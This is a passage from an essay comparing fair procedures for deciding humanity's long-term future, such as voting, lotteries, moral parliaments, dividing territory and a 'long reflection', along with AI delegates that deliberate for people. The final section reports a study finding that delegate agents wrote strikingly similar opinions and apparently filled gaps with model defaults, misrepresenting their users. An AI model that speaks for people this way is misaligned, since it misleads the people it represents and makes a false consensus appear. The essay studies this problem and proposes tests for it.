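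Asking each procedure to judge itself doesn't settle which one to use, because each procedure confirms itself and the outcome depends on which was in place first. Suppose 60% of people want decisions by simple majority and 40% want to require unanimity. If they vote by simple majority, simple majority wins. If changing the rules requires unanimity, the 40% can keep the unanimity rule for as long as they want.

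Estlund argues that the regress is a problem for Waldron, to whom he attributes three claims: that political power is legitimate only if its basis is beyond reasonable objection, that people can reasonably disagree about any account of fairness or legitimacy, and that fair majority votes are legitimate. The first two imply that no procedure is legitimate, which contradicts the third. Estlund would give up the second. He thinks some objections to democracy must count as unreasonable, even if the people who raise them are neither crazy nor vicious. This stops the regress in theory, but it discounts the objectors' disagreement, which a fair procedure was supposed to avoid.

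In many countries, custom settles which procedures people use. Hampshire, following David Hume, thinks people come to accept procedures because they are familiar and have worked before, even though the procedures began as untidy compromises. Nobody has customs for dividing galaxies. People could extend the customs they have, perhaps through a treaty between governments, but existing institutions reflect who was powerful when they began and give digital minds no vote.

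The most promising way out is to find a procedure that each person prefers to continuing the argument, which requires less agreement than justifying one at every level. In the example above, the two parties could toss a coin between the first rule and the last. On average, party 1 would get 0.559 and party 2 would get 0.684, which is almost as good for both as the best deals available and far better than nothing. They could accept the toss for different reasons, or just because they want to stop arguing.

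This works best when both sides have much to lose. If party 1 could take most of the resources by force, it might prefer fighting to a coin toss, and party 2 would have to offer it better odds. The regress would still end, but at a procedure that favours the stronger party. People who want fair terms therefore have a reason to agree on them before anyone becomes that powerful. Forethought observes that people don't yet know what they would value after reflection. This uncertainty is another reason to agree on fair terms early, because it works like a thin veil of ignorance.

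### Comparing four procedures

Suppose 60% of people belong to group A and 40% to group B, and they have to decide how to use the Solar System and the distant galaxies. Group A puts 90 of its 100 points on the Solar System and 10 on the galaxies. Group B does the opposite.

| Procedure | Points for A | Points for B | How people could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each question | 100 | 0 | Control which options reach the vote |
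| Lottery in which one random person decides everything | 60 on average | 40 on average | Add people to the draw |
| Moral parliament | 90 | 90 | Pretend to care more than they do |
| Division of both places in proportion to numbers | 60, or 90 after a swap | 40, or 90 after a swap | Claim the best places and refuse to trade |

A majority vote gives the minority nothing, however strongly its members care about the issue. A majority that already wins every vote also has no reason to trade with them. Minorities do better when different people make up the majority on different questions, but if people are permanently divided between two moral outlooks, the same side might lose every time.

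The lottery gives the minority a real chance and removes any reason to lie, because anyone whose name is drawn gets what they said they wanted. But it also gives terrible views a chance. If one person in 1,000 wanted to fill the galaxies with suffering, there would be a 0.1% chance of that happening everywhere. Drawing a separate name for each of 1,000 galaxies would be less of a gamble. Group B would almost certainly get between 350 and 450 of them, but the people who wanted suffering would get one on average.

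Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the moral parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right, and does what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. A society could instead allocate seats according to how many people hold each view. The delegates of two views, A and B, could then swap votes, so that A's delegates decide about the Solar System and B's delegates decide about the galaxies.

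A parliament that decides by simple majority would have the same problem as a vote, because A's delegates could win without trading. Bostrom suggested that the delegates should bargain as if each proposal's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes, although the most popular proposal would actually pass. That can work for imaginary delegates, but real ones would know the actual rule, so a real parliament would have to choose by a lottery with those chances or protect minorities in some other way.

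Dividing territory requires the least agreement, because people don't have to agree about how anyone uses their share. It appeals to people who, like Leibo and colleagues, expect moral disagreement to last. But it doesn't help people who care about what happens in other people's galaxies, and someone would have to stop the worst abuses there. Groups also have to agree on how large each share is. Dividing by population would give B 40%, while dividing by present wealth might give it almost nothing.

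Starting power also affects the other three procedures, because it influences who decides which people count. Digital minds make this problem much more serious, since a person who could copy herself a billion times could dominate a vote, a lottery or a parliament. If each copy is a person with her own interests, it seems unfair to make them all share one vote. But giving each copy a full vote would shift political power to whoever can afford the most computers.

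No procedure does best on all three counts. The most defensible arrangement is probably a mixture: a few common prohibitions, territory for groups that want to live differently, and a parliament with strong minority rights to decide everything else. People would disagree about what each part should cover, but less than the whole future would be at stake.

### Could people agree on what to do first?

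People who disagree about what the best society would be might still agree to reflect before deciding. MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best society would be before doing anything irreversible. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill introduces the broader idea of a "viatopia", a stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even though nobody can yet say what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

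MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. Some things are useful to a society whatever its members want, such as material wealth, scientific knowledge, peace, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. His provisional list also includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and organising debate so that better arguments win over time.

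The first group of goods would probably attract wide support, because it resembles the agreement people already have that health and money are useful for pursuing other goals. The second is more controversial. A believer certain that scripture is true may see no point in keeping other futures possible, and may not want her children to reflect on their values. People who disagree about euthanasia also disagree about which arguments are better, so both sides could support a debate in which the better arguments win and still object that the worse ones were winning.

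Waiting also favors some values over others. Someone who cares about what happens over billions of years loses little if humanity thinks for a century before settling other galaxies. But if society also put off decisions about factory farming for that century, factory farms would kill more than seven trillion land animals at the current rate, a great loss to anyone who cares most about farm animals. An interim agreement would be fairer if it postponed only irreversible decisions and let people keep arguing about harms that are already happening.

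Arel (2025) argues in *Viatopia and Buy-In* that most people would accept such a state, because advanced AI could easily meet their main needs and they would then be content. That may be true, but the few who could ignore the agreement would also have to consent to it. A government that expected to win a race for the galaxies, for example, would have to give up its lead. Whoever enforced the pause would also need the power to stop everyone else from settling space, and might be reluctant to give up that power when the pause ended. Arel adds that humanity might reflect well but not act on its conclusions.

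Agreeing to wait can still be easier than agreeing on a final settlement, because neither side has to admit that it is wrong. The expansionist and the preservationist could both sign a treaty that forbids launching probes for 100 years, each expecting to win the argument before it expires. At least one of them would be disappointed, and by then they would need a procedure for deciding what to do next.

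### Can AI delegates deliberate for people?

Any of these procedures would need people to take part in a huge number of decisions. Eight billion people can't all discuss the rights of every kind of digital mind, and even with the Habermas Machine, participants have to read, write and vote. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems could take part on people's behalf.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions while the user is away, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, and ranks statements that the agents have proposed as common positions. The site combines the rankings to choose a winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one action that may have misrepresented them. When the paper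 was written, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as similar to one another (0.747).

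Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people interviewed may already have held more unusual views. Similar wording can also hide different positions. But the most natural explanation is that the agents filled gaps in their notes with what language models tend to write on the subject. If so, a billion delegates could reach a consensus that mostly reflected how a few companies had trained them, and people would appear to have converged without being consulted.

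Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group's final statement. No method was best at producing both statements that the agents recognised as their own view and statements that a policymaker could use. Human committees also struggle to do both, but their members know what they gave up to reach agreement.

In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that AI should support people's deliberation rather than replace it. They would have AI summarise thousands of contributions, translate between languages and keep discussions civil, while people make the judgments. They cite evidence that people who deliberate become better informed and more tolerant of opposing views. People are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they think the process was fair and inclusive. Someone who sends a delegate misses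 the benefits of hearing other people's views, and may not feel that her own were considered.

That is a serious problem for a procedure meant to make losing acceptable. The preservationist might live with a decision to settle the galaxies if she had argued against it and her opponents had answered her. She has less reason to accept it if her agent conceded the point to a million other agents in a second and she only found out afterward. Delegates seem better suited to minor decisions, or to finding deals that people then discuss and vote on themselves.

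Before anyone gives delegates more authority, researchers could test them with sealed forecasts, as they could test an AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes. They would compare each delegate's ranking of the proposed statements with its user's own ranking. The delegates would need to do well for people with unusual views as well as on average, because a fair procedure has to protect those people and a typical answer would misrepresent them most.
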